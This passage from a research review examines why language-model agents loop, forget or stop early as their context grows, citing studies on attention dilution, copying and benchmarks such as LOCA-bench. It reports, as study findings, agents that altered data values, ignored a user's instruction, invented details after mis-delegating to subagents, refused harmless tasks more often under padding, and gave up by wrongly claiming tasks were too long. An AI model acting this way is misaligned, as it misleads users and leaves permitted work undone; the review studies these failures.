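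A model that Nakanishi trained with this method on sequences of 1,024 tokens could find a planted number in contexts about ten times as long. The same model with ordinary softmax failed beyond short contexts. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dilution, because Nakanishi first changed how both models encoded positions, without retraining them, and this harmed the ordinary model even at short lengths.

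Gollapudi and colleagues provide a better test, because their setup rules out unfamiliar positions. They trained one version of BlockSearch with length-aware softmax. In another, the model ranked the documents by its own attention scores at layer 16, and the later layers could attend only to the top 256. With 10,000 documents, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Version | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
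|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Length-aware softmax | 16.5 | 56.8 |
| Top 256 documents only | 18.8 | 78.5 |
| Both changes | 20.5 | 72.5 |
| Conventional retriever | 20.2 | 79.5 |

This is good evidence that competition for attention caused much of the collapse. Length-aware softmax is stronger evidence than the shortlist because it left all 10,000 documents in place and still recovered more than half of the lost accuracy on HotpotQA. The shortlist worked better when used alone, but it also returned the later layers to 256 documents, the number used in training, so reduced competition may not explain all of its benefit.

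Sparse attention gives most tokens a weight of exactly zero. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) replaced softmax with entmax, which ignores any token whose score falls below a threshold. They trained small models on 64-token inputs to recall which items went together, then tested them on inputs 1,024 times as long. Entmax with an adjustment for length scored 95.3%, and softmax scored 3.0%. Softmax still scored 97.8% at 64 times the training length, so dispersion did serious damage only on much longer inputs.

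Sparsity alone was not enough, as entmax without the adjustment for length scored only 9.3% on the longest inputs. On a sorting task, every method scored zero on lists of 512 items, eight times the training length. By the formula, an eightfold increase in length raises the required gap by only 2.1, so the models had probably not learned a way of sorting that works on longer lists. None of the changes to the attention weights fixed this failure of length generalization.

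*DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) applied a related method to larger language models. The method left out 75% of the context at each step and was about as accurate as full attention. If dilution had been seriously hurting the full-attention model, removing most of the competing tokens should have improved accuracy, unless the method also dropped some tokens that mattered.

### Positions that a model has not seen

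Length generalization can fail even without attention dilution. Most language models encode position by rotating the numbers that represent each token, so that the attention score between two tokens depends partly on the distance between them. A text longer than any in training contains distances that did not occur in training.

In *Recursive Sparse Attention*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested several remedies on Qwen3-4B, a model trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, using the RULER tasks at about a million tokens. YaRN, a common method that rescales the rotations, scored 1.6 out of 100. A method that renumbers positions to keep every distance within the trained range scored 40.0. Every token still competed for attention with both methods, so the difference must come from how they handle positions, and dilution can't have been the whole cause of the collapse.

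Wang and colleagues' own method scored 60.5. It kept all distances below 4,096 and cut the number of competing entries to about 1% of the context. Because it made both changes at once, the further gain can't be attributed to either one alone.

Du and colleagues still found losses when they masked the filler between evidence and question, which also left distance as the remaining explanation. But Liu's experiments cast doubt on masking as a test of length. With 32,000 tokens of filler, masking lowered Qwen2.5's retrieval accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. Masking creates a jump in position with no visible tokens in between, which never occurs in training.

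Blank spaces, the other filler that Du and colleagues used to limit distraction, were also a poor choice. In Liu's tests, 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered a general knowledge score from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%. Liu did not test visible neutral text beyond 4,096 tokens on these questions, so length alone may still harm reasoning, but the evidence is weaker than it first appeared.

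### What happens when the first tokens disappear

An older result shows how a long text can turn a model's output into gibberish. A system can save memory by limiting the cache, the model's internal record of the tokens it has read, to the most recent ones. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tried this with Llama 2 13B on a long book and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each point. Perplexity was 5,158 when the cache held the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it held the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

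The meaning of the first four tokens hardly mattered, since replacing them with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60. Xiao and colleagues call such tokens attention sinks. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so an attention head must distribute its full weight even when no token is relevant. Every later position can attend to the first tokens, which makes them a convenient place for that weight. Removing them takes a large term out of the softmax denominator, and their weight shifts to tokens that would normally receive very little.

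Sinks also show that attention weight doesn't reliably show what information a model uses. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) compared two copies of a small model trained with different objectives. One put 31.6% of its attention on the first token and the other 4.9%, yet they recalled information equally well. Adding an artificial sink doesn't fix dilution. When Gollapudi and colleagues trained BlockSearch with one, its score on 10,000 MS MARCO documents rose only from 0.2% to 2.5%.

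The collapse that Xiao and colleagues found probably does not explain the breakdowns in the vending-machine runs, although that harness also discarded the oldest text. The harness shortened the text itself, so the model would have had to process what remained from scratch, with new first tokens to serve as sinks. Xiao and colleagues found that recomputing the window this way kept perplexity low.

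### Limits in current models

Llama 2's training length was only about 4,000 tokens, so text could easily exceed it, and the model's predictions failed when that happened. Agents built on current models seldom exceed the training length. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), both models in that open-weight family handle a million tokens without any special extension. Harnesses such as Codex also compact the history before the context window fills. The most likely exceptions are agents that run on small open models, such as Qwen3-4B, when a developer has extended the window beyond the trained length.

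Performance may also decline within the context window. Wang and colleagues point out that suitable training documents become scarcer as the target length increases, so a model may have had much less training at 900,000 tokens than at 50,000. This would cause a gradual decline rather than a sudden collapse.

Some current models have also moved away from the attention that the dispersion theorem describes. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes the layout of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller model in its family. In 21 of its 41 global attention layers, each head attends to only the 512 entries that a selection step ranks highest. The other 20 layers use a version of the context compressed 128 to 1, which leaves about 7,800 entries at a million tokens. With a gap of 10, a relevant entry would keep 74% of the weight among 7,800 entries, compared with 2% among a million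 tokens. This assumes that compression preserves the gap, which it may not. The selection step can also miss something important.

DeepSeek adopted this design mainly to save computing power and memory, but it also offers a way to test whether dilution causes loops in agents. If so, agents with sparse attention should loop less than similar agents with full attention at the same context length. None of these studies made that comparison.

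### From missed information to repeated actions

In the retrieval experiments, dilution led to wrong answers, such as the code from the wrong document. An agent with diluted attention might likewise overlook the record of an earlier search and repeat the search, which would explain one repeated action but not a loop.

Each repetition adds another record of the same search to the context. If k records each have the gap g, their combined weight is

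k e^g / (k e^g + n − k).

If each record of a repeated action scores 10 logits above the other tokens in a million-token context, one record gets 0.02 of the attention weight, ten together get 0.18, and about 45 get half. Each repetition adds a record, so the agent should become less likely to miss what it has done, and dilution alone predicts that loops weaken as they continue. A loop lasts only if the agent repeats the action even though the record is easy to find, perhaps because it copies the pattern in its own history.

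## How an agent's own history can lead it to repeat itself

Copying might explain why a loop lasts, which attention dilution alone can't. Language models tend to continue the patterns in their context, and much of an agent's context is a record of its own actions.

### How a model continues a pattern

Much of this copying comes from induction heads, a type of attention head that *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) examines in models of various sizes. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, an induction head makes B more likely to come next. In small models, this takes two steps:

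1. A head in an early layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so B now carries the information that it followed A.
2. When the model reaches the second A, the induction head in a later layer attends to tokens that followed an A. It finds B and raises B's probability.

Suppose an agent has searched a project for the setting "timeout_ms" and found nothing. If it later starts another search command, the opening tokens match the old one, and induction heads make the same completion more likely whether or not the first search worked. The same mechanism lets a model reproduce an unfamiliar file name or follow the format of an example, so developers can't simply remove it.

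Agents also repeat themselves in different words, for example by rephrasing a search that already failed. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second type of induction head that copies whole words rather than single tokens. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. An agent could therefore repeat an old action in new words without triggering a detector that looks for identical calls.

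Induction heads probably explain only part of this repetition. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compared the layers that contain induction heads with the layers that contain neurons linked to repetition. The two sets of layers lined up fairly well in Gemma 2B, but not in Pythia 2.8B or Llama 3.2 3B.

### Each repeat makes the next more likely

Copying traps a model in a loop if each repetition makes the next more likely. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Learning to Break the Loop*, using a model with 750 million parameters. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. They fed the model each one repeated 100 times in a row and recorded the probability it gave to every token.

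When a sentence appeared a second time, the model gave more than 90% of its tokens a higher probability than it had the first time. The probabilities kept rising with further repeats until they leveled off. Even the random strings showed the effect, but it was stronger for sentences that already had a high probability. A model that always picks the most probable next token writes sentences of this kind, so its own output is especially easy for it to repeat. The model probably did not learn this repetition from examples, since only about 0.02% of the sentences in its training data repeat the one before.

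### Loops in reasoning models

More recent models also loop, especially on certain tasks. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Their benchmark, LoopBench, has 700 problems across seven tasks. Three tasks involve many-digit arithmetic, such as long division, and four require tracking many steps or cases, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Their instructions require the model to write out every step.

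Duan and colleagues counted a numerical loop when repeated digits ran past 500 tokens, which is longer than any problem requires. They counted a statement loop when a model kept repeating the same sentence or group of sentences. These are some of the results, as percentages of all problems:

| Model | Type | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 19.1 | 37.1 |
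| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Standard chat | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 18.9 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-base | No chat or reasoning training | 20.6 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Reasoning | 4.4 | 0.3 |

On two other difficult benchmarks, covering competition mathematics and graduate-level questions, no model looped on more than 10% of problems, and Claude and Gemini never looped. How often models loop therefore depends heavily on the kind of task. Reasoning training seems to affect statement loops, but reasoning models also write much more text, so this comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of length.

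Duan and colleagues then examined the internal states of two of the open models. Statement loops usually began when the model could not solve the problem but kept trying, in passages full of words such as "But" and "Wait". At this stage the sentences still differed, but the model's internal states were already cycling through the same few patterns. A detector that monitored these states caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before any exact repetition, on average at least 1,300 tokens ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal outputs.

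One proposed explanation for why loops persist is that the model attends mostly to the first few tokens of the context and roughly the last 128. Once a loop fills those recent tokens, the model attends mainly to its own repetition, which makes another round more likely. Attention to the repeated text rose as loops continued, but this correlation does not establish that the attention kept them going.

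If the explanation is right, a loop needs only enough repetition to fill the recent text, which can happen even in a short context. The explanation also fits loops within one reply better than repeated tool calls, because a single tool result can run to thousands of tokens, which would put the agent's previous action far outside the last 128 tokens.

### The agent that played Pokémon

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, describes an agent that played the video game Pokémon Blue using Gemini 2.5 Pro and a harness built by Joel Zhang, an independent developer. The agent finished the game twice, but when its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, it tended to repeat actions from its history instead of forming new plans. The model's context window could hold about a million tokens.

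Google calls this observation anecdotal. It concerns one agent in one game, and the report gives no repetition rates for short and long contexts. There was also no control, such as the same game position with a shorter history. An agent stuck for a long time has both a longer history and more repeated actions to copy, so the observation can't show which of the two matters.

The harness makes the observation harder to interpret. It listed the agent's actions in the context, but every 100 turns it replaced the list with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries again. The context also held the agent's goals and a growing map of the places it had explored. If the repetition occurred with this version of the harness, much of the long context was not a record of individual actions. But Zhang changed the harness during the first run, and Google does not say which version produced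 the behavior.

Google also describes "context poisoning", in which the agent keeps acting on false information that has entered its goals and summaries. For example, the agent spent many hours looking for an item called Tea, which exists only in later remakes of the game. Google considers this problem closely related to the loops. A false goal could keep an agent repeating useless actions regardless of the context's length.

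A long context did not always prevent new plans. The harness could call a separate instance of Gemini 2.5 Pro to find routes through the game's mazes. This instance often worked with more than 100,000 tokens and found routes of up to 150 actions. It isn't a proper control because it had a narrower task and its own prompt, but its routes show that the model could still plan with a context that long.

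Separately, the agent appeared to panic when its Pokémon were low on health or on the points they need to use moves. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it needed to heal them or escape. Its play also got worse, and for stretches it stopped calling the route finder. Google links this behavior to trouble in the game and does not mention context length. The evidence is again informal, although the behavior happened often enough for viewers of the live stream to notice.

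### Length or content

Two hypotheses could explain why an agent with a long history repeats itself. The first is that length weakens the instructions. The system prompt, which contains them, stays the same size while the history grows, so it receives a smaller share of attention and copying takes over. The second is that the content of the history is responsible, and a short context full of repeats would have the same effect. They make opposite predictions in two cases:

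| History | If length weakens the instructions | If content is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Long and varied | Much repetition | Little repetition |
| Short and repetitive | Little repetition | Much repetition |

Failing agents usually have histories that are both long and repetitive, for which both hypotheses predict repetition.

The evidence is better for short, repetitive histories. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on simulated office tasks that needed only a few tool calls. Gumaan measured how likely each model was to make a chosen faulty call, with and without a record of that call and its error message in the context. Adding the record raised the call's average probability, relative to three alternatives, from 0.06 to 0.54, when it should have lowered it. Recording the same failure two or three times raised the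 probability further.

The presence of the failed call itself accounted for 83% of the copying effect. Most of the effect remained when Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgment, so the models were not simply misunderstanding the error. The effect also persisted when the acknowledgment was as long as the error message, so the extra length was not the cause. Telling the models not to repeat failed calls made no measurable difference to the probability of repetition, but replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

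This strongly supports the content hypothesis in small models, but larger models may behave differently. Within each model family, Gumaan found less copying in the larger versions. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found a sharper contrast in a game where the model chooses among ten buttons with different rewards. They gave the model a history in which one button appeared up to 100 times in a row. Gemma 2 2B chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, while Gemma 2 27B did so 14% of the time, close to the 10% expected from random choice. The larger model mostly chose the button with the best reward so far, which can also lead it to repeat an action, but for a different reason.

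The evidence on long, varied histories is indirect. *Read More, Think More* (2026) tested web agents with no record of the pages they had seen, or with a record covering their last four or nine steps. Agents with more history tended to repeat their previous action less often, especially when they did little reasoning. This counts against the idea that added text by itself causes repetition, although nine steps is a short history for an agent.

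Removing history can even cause loops. Gumaan tested a 500-million-parameter model on whole tasks. With failures left in the history as usual, 31% of the model's failed actions were exact repeats of earlier failures. Deleting each failure from the history raised that share to 80%, because the model always chose its most likely output and now faced the same context as before. So a record of an action can help an agent avoid repeating it, though it can also give the agent something to copy.

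Measurements of attention give some support to the length hypothesis. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied agents in eight text environments, including mazes and online shopping. As the history grew, the system prompt received a smaller share of attention and the agent's own earlier replies received a larger one. Much of the attention to earlier replies went to matching positions, as we would expect if the agent were copying them. For example, the tenth token of a new reply attended strongly to tokens near the tenth position in earlier replies.

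However, the environment's responses also accumulated as the history grew, and their share of attention stayed about the same. If the instructions lost attention only because there was more text, the responses' share should have grown too. The agent's own replies seem to attract attention for another reason, perhaps because they resemble what the model is about to write.

Wan and colleagues also compared ways of limiting the history. Qwen3-8B's average score across the eight environments was 54.4 with the full history and 64.9 with only the last six rounds. It was 68.9 when the harness let the history grow to twelve rounds before cutting it back to the latest one. The last two methods gave the model about the same amount of history on average, so average length doesn't explain the difference between them. Regularly cutting the history back to one round may have interrupted the copying, but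 the task scores don't measure how often the agents repeated themselves. Keeping the full history also helped in some cases. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0 on household tasks with the full history and 52.5 with the last six rounds.

The researchers then trained each model to prefer the actions it had chosen with shorter histories. Attention to matching positions fell by more than 10%. With the full history, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 54.4 to 59.0, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell slightly, from 48.3 to 47.9. This suggests that the attention pattern isn't the main cause of the agents' poor results, since reducing it helped only one of the two models.

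The length hypothesis also requires the instructions to lose influence faster than the actions the agent might copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) found that standard models with 1.7 billion parameters became worse at copying a random sequence as the original moved further back, even within the length they were trained on, so an action from 100,000 tokens ago should be harder to copy than a recent one. But an agent in a loop always has a recent copy of its action, while its instructions usually stay at the start of the context.

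Both hypotheses could be partly true. Repeated actions could give the agent a pattern to continue, and a long history could weaken the influence of instructions that would interrupt it. To separate the two effects, researchers could give the same agent long and short histories, with and without repeated actions, and count how often it repeats itself next. None of these studies tested all four combinations.

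## What agents do as their context grows

Researchers have lengthened agents' contexts to test premise 3, that long contexts lead to loops and incoherence. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) does this by enlarging the environment in which an agent works while keeping its instructions the same. In one task, the agent has to gather the details of final exams from a university's course website and from emails, then enter them in a spreadsheet. A generator can add courses, exams and distracting messages without changing the request.

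Zeng and colleagues measured the size of an environment by running scripted tool calls that fetched everything an agent would need to read, then counting the tokens. They built 15 tasks at seven sizes, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, and made five random versions of each, which gives 75 samples at each size. A run succeeded only if its final state, such as the finished spreadsheet, matched the correct one. These are the success rates, in percent:

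| Model | Context window | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 96K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 45.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0 | 70.7 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 44.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0 | 57.3 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130K | 78.7 | 80.0 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 16.0 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
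| MiniMax M2.1 | 200K | 69.3 | 62.7 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 22.7 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 200K | 76.0 | 69.3 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 14.7 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260K | 74.7 | 56.0 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 13.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest in the smallest environments but lost 81 points as the environments grew. GPT-5.2 started lower but scored highest in the largest environments. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash typically weren't close to their context limits when they failed. In the largest environments, their runs averaged 158,000 and 142,000 tokens, about 40% of GPT-5.2's context window and 14% of Gemini's.

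### Agents that stop too soon

Zeng and colleagues read the agents' transcripts and found four kinds of failure that were rare in small environments: weaker reasoning, forgotten instructions, altered facts and too little exploration. In the exam task, one agent used the course announcements but ignored the emails, so its spreadsheet was incomplete. Another changed a file's column names after the user told it not to. Zeng and colleagues write that this agent never inspected the file, but their transcript shows it opening the file, so the case is a better example of forgetting. In a factory task, an agent retrieved a vibration reading of 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46, turning a normal value into a false alarm.

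The failure to explore is the least like a loop, because the agent makes too few calls rather than too many. One agent looking for certain products in an online shop fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped, although the shop had more than 200.

The average number of tool calls points the same way. It rose with the size of the environment up to 96,000 tokens and then leveled off in every model except Claude:

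| Model | Calls at 8K | Calls at 96K | Calls at 256K | Tokens of tool output at 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.0 | 56.7 | 93.9 | 1,538,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.8 | 45.5 | 42.4 | 125,000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.9 | 33.2 | 33.7 | 138,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.2 | 51.9 | 48.4 | 172,000 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 19.9 | 31.8 | 33.4 | 53,000 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23.3 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 73,000 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 24.4 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 87,000 |

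The number of calls did not keep climbing, as it should have if long contexts often sent agents into loops. Six of the seven models read less text than the largest environments contained. Efficiency may explain some of this gap, since an agent can use code or a database query to pick out the lines it needs. But success rates were so low that much of the gap was probably due to agents skipping text they should have read.

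Claude read about six times as much text as the largest environments contained. Its window held 200,000 tokens, and the harness discarded the oldest text once a run exceeded that. Zeng and colleagues conclude that Claude had to call its tools again to recover the discarded text. Chen and colleagues' definition counts fetching the same page twice as a loop, even though the second fetch here restores missing text. The restored text pushes out other text, so an agent whose environment is larger than its window could go on fetching indefinitely. The cause would be too little room in the window rather than too much text, and the same may be true when an agent loops after summarization.

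Truncation doesn't always have this effect. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the smallest window, at 130,000 tokens, but made slightly fewer calls at 256,000 tokens than at 96,000. Claude's extra reading came mainly from longer results rather than extra calls. Between the two largest sizes, its calls rose by 21% while the text they returned grew almost fivefold.

So LOCA-bench shows little sign of loops apart from this re-reading, but it can't rule them out. The average could stay flat even if a few runs looped, provided other runs stopped early. Zeng and colleagues also did not count exact repeats or say how common each kind of failure was.

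### More text or more work

A larger environment also means more work, and so more chances to make a mistake. An agent might have to record 200 exams instead of 20, and a single mistake fails the run. If an agent handled each exam correctly 99% of the time, regardless of context length, it would complete 82% of the runs with 20 exams and 13% of those with 200. Its success rate would fall about as steeply as Claude's did, without any context rot.

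Later results show that the amount of work in the largest environments doesn't make failure inevitable. *Context as an Environment* (2026) reports that MiniMax M3 scored 49.3% at 256,000 tokens with a plain harness, compared with 5.3% for the older M2.1. Scroll, a system in which Qwen3.8-Max manages its context through code, scored 89.3% at 128,000 tokens and 86.7% at 256,000. These systems differ in both model and harness, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference in scores.

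*Beyond Memory* (2026) compares ways of keeping the record on the same tasks. Agents that worked from their raw history generally did worse as the environment grew. Agents that kept an updated description of the current situation and open requirements performed about the same from 96,000 to 256,000 tokens. Since both groups had the same tasks, the form of the record must matter too. However, the second method also included checks for inconsistent updates and stalled progress, which might help with larger tasks at any context length.

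Zeng and colleagues tested several remedies of their own in environments of 128,000 tokens. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Strategy | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 21.3 | 10.7 |
| Delete old tool results | 40.0 | 24.0 | 12.0 |
| Delete old reasoning | 37.3 | 28.0 | 12.0 |
| Compact the history | 36.0 | 24.0 | 13.3 |
| Report the remaining room after each call | 41.3 | 33.3 | 4.0 |
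| Let the agent keep notes in files | 44.0 | 30.7 | 8.0 |
| Let the agent call tools from code | 49.3 | 30.7 | 24.0 |

Many of these differences are too small to mean much, since 2.7 points is two runs out of 75. The three strategies that shorten the history also had little chance to help GPT-5.2 and Gemini, because they took effect only at 200,000 tokens and these models' runs normally averaged 141,000 and 101,000. DeepSeek's threshold was 100,000, so compaction did take effect. Its runs grew from 191,000 tokens to almost 1.5 million, and two more of them succeeded. Zeng and colleagues explain that compaction let the agent continue past its usual limit, but they do not report how much of the extra activity was repetition.

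Calling tools from code was the most reliable remedy. The agent writes a short program that fetches every page of a catalog and returns only the matching products, so most of the text never enters the context. This also raised Claude's score from 34.0% to 40.0%, or to 49.3% with Anthropic's own version of the feature. The gains suggest that long tool outputs hurt performance, but a program also works through a list more systematically than a model does, so the shorter context can't explain all of the improvement.

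More elaborate harnesses can make agents perform worse. Claude scored only 26.7% in Anthropic's agent framework, which includes compaction and lets an agent delegate work to subagents. In some runs, Claude launched many subagents without giving them the tools they needed, then had to do the work itself and invented some of the details.

### Irrelevant text around a fixed task

Padding the context with irrelevant text makes it longer without giving the agent extra work. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) used tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, along with harmless versions of the same tasks. They chose the easiest variants, which tell the agent which tool to call first and give step-by-step instructions. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, and in one case 800,000, either before or after the task description.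 The padding was random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles related to the task, or descriptions of other tasks.

When random tokens followed the task description, results varied widely by model. Grok 4 Fast, which has a two-million-token window, dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and scored zero on harmless tasks at 200,000. GPT-4.1 nano fell from 80% to 40% on harmless tasks, while DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only about 10 points. Hadeliya and colleagues did not test GPT-5 on harmless tasks with more than 10,000 tokens of padding, because its early results were stable and the runs were expensive.

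The required work did not change, so the added text must have caused the losses. Its content mattered as well as its length, since GPT-4.1 nano did best with fiction and worst with descriptions of other tasks, which could be mistaken for instructions. Padding also did more damage after the task description than before it, and a real agent's context is similar, with the task near the beginning and a long history after it. These results give some support to the idea that length weakens the influence of instructions, although a block of random tokens is a poor imitation of an agent's history.

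Hadeliya and colleagues write that Grok 4 Fast's behavior between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens resembles mode collapse. They are describing its scores, which converged on the same value for all four kinds of padding. Matching scores don't show that the agent was looping, although "mode collapse" usually describes a model whose outputs narrow to a few types. An agent that fails every task will get the same scores whether it loops, stops or writes nonsense.

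The study's two main measures, task completion and refusal, don't distinguish between these outcomes. Refusals account for some of the failures. GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered many of the added refusals they saw. Most of the agents that refused did so at the start rather than breaking down midway. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell along with its completion rate, so it must have failed in some other way that the scores don't identify.

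### Histories of equal length

An agent's history can reach 128,000 tokens through hundreds of short exchanges or a few very long ones. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLongBench*, compared the two using a guessing game where a player must identify a hidden Pokémon. In the concise version, a search tool returned only the Pokémon that met all the player's conditions. In the verbose version, it returned a full list for each condition, so the same number of tokens covered far fewer rounds. A simulator played the games, and the models then answered questions about the histories.

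Some questions concerned the game's feedback on earlier guesses, and others concerned the output of the search tool. For each type, Fang and colleagues calculated how many tokens a model had to go through to find and combine the evidence for one answer. GPT-4.1's results with 128,000-token histories were:

| History | Question about | Tokens needed for an answer | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few long rounds | Game feedback | 536 | 68.2 |
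| Many short rounds | Game feedback | 2,044 | 47.3 |
| Many short rounds | Tool output | 3,041 | 36.0 |
| Few long rounds | Tool output | 11,440 | 25.3 |

Accuracy varied by 43 points even though total length stayed the same. Questions about the feedback were harder with more rounds, which suggests that the number of steps can matter independently of length. But questions about tool output were easier with more rounds, because each list was shorter. All four results are consistent with accuracy falling as the amount of text needed to answer a question grows, but four averages from one model are limited evidence for a general rule.

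These failures are errors of memory and tracking. The models only answered questions about finished games, so they had no chance to repeat an action. The study can show why an agent might lose track of its situation, but not whether it would then loop, guess or give up.

### When a model thinks it is running out of room

Context anxiety, the tendency to wrap up near an expected context limit, is another reason agents stop early. When Cognition adapted its coding agent, Devin, to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it noticed that the model managed its own context in unusual ways. *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (2025), a thread on Cognition's findings, reports that the model summarized its work aggressively near the end of its context window. According to *The model that learned to worry*, an essay on the episode, the model's estimates of its remaining tokens were oddly precise but consistently too low.

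Cognition stopped the model from wrapping up early by switching to a version with a one-million-token window and capping the context at 200,000 tokens. The model could use no more text than before, so this is good evidence that the apparent limit mattered more than the actual length of the context. However, the evidence comes from an engineering team's experience, not a controlled experiment, and the two versions of the model may also have differed in other ways.

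Anthropic's experience fits this account. Compaction shortens the text the model has to read, but Anthropic found that compaction alone did not solve the problem in Sonnet 4.5, and the company's harness needed full resets. If length had been the only cause, compaction should have been enough.

Models can say a task is too long to complete even when the prompt is short. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six reasoning models 270 Tower of Hanoi puzzles, in which the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk. All the solutions fit within the models' limits. A panel of language models then looked for statements that a puzzle was too long to complete. Such statements accompanied 73.4% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66.3% of DeepSeek-R1's, but only 10.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

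Sonnet 4.5's low share is surprising because that model made the term popular. The term may cover two different behaviors, since estimating how much text a puzzle will take may be a different problem from estimating how much of the context window is left in a long session.

Igbinedion and colleagues compared answers by the same model to puzzles of the same size and found that accuracy was 15 points lower in answers that expressed this worry. Models that expressed it overestimated the number of tokens involved by about 24%, while the others underestimated it by 19%. The researchers argue that overestimation leads models to give up. However, they asked for the estimates only after the models had answered, and a model that has just called a puzzle too long might well give a high estimate to be consistent.

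Training can reduce the behavior. Igbinedion and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on correct solutions that showed no such worry. On seven-disk puzzles, which were left out of the training, the measured rate of worry fell from 0.63 to 0.34. But the success rate rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, so most of the original failures on these puzzles probably happened because the model lacked the ability to solve them. The clearest gain was in finding the shortest path through a small grid, where accuracy rose from 3.3% to 30.0%.

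### Stating a limit without imposing it

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) varied what a small open model was told about its token budget as it repaired faulty programs in up to ten attempts. When told it had 1,532 tokens, a limit that was not enforced, the model solved 76.5% of the tasks and used an average of 9,281 tokens, six times the stated amount. It solved 73.5% when no budget was mentioned. The stated limit evidently did not make the model give up, but it had few chances to quit because the harness kept prompting it until the tests passed or the attempts ran out.

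Nabi and colleagues also found that changing a prompt can have effects unrelated to the meaning of the change. With the limit enforced, adding a neutral sentence about the task being part of a batch raised the success rate from 53.5% to 60.7%. Stating the budget instead raised it to 57.9%. Researchers who compared only the budget message with no message would have credited the budget for an improvement that any sentence might have produced.

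Agents that choose when to stop can be much more sensitive to a stated limit. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents that knew their action budget tended to keep going until the deadline, even when their source of information kept failing. Doubling the budget from 8 to 16 actions moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth and roughly doubled their calls to the failing source, with no gain in success. An agent can therefore quit early if it believes little room remains, or keep repeating useless actions if its budget is generous.

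Reports of the remaining context space had similarly mixed effects in LOCA-bench. They increased the average length of GPT-5.2's runs from 141,000 to 617,000 tokens, and its score rose by 2.7 points. DeepSeek's runs became shorter, and its score fell from 10.7% to 4.0%.

### Whether newer models still do it

Anthropic found that the behavior had largely gone in Claude Opus 4.5, though it gives no rate. Its *Scaling Managed Agents* says that the resets became "dead weight" when the company ran the same harness with that model.

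Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, still tends to wrap up when a harness warns it that it is running low on context. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) gave four models a tool for summarizing parts of their own history and warned them when they neared a set limit. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, Opus 5.5 usually gave a final answer after its first warning, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro usually summarized their history and continued. At tight limits, Opus 5.5 also did worse on document research when it managed its own history than when the harness compacted it automatically.

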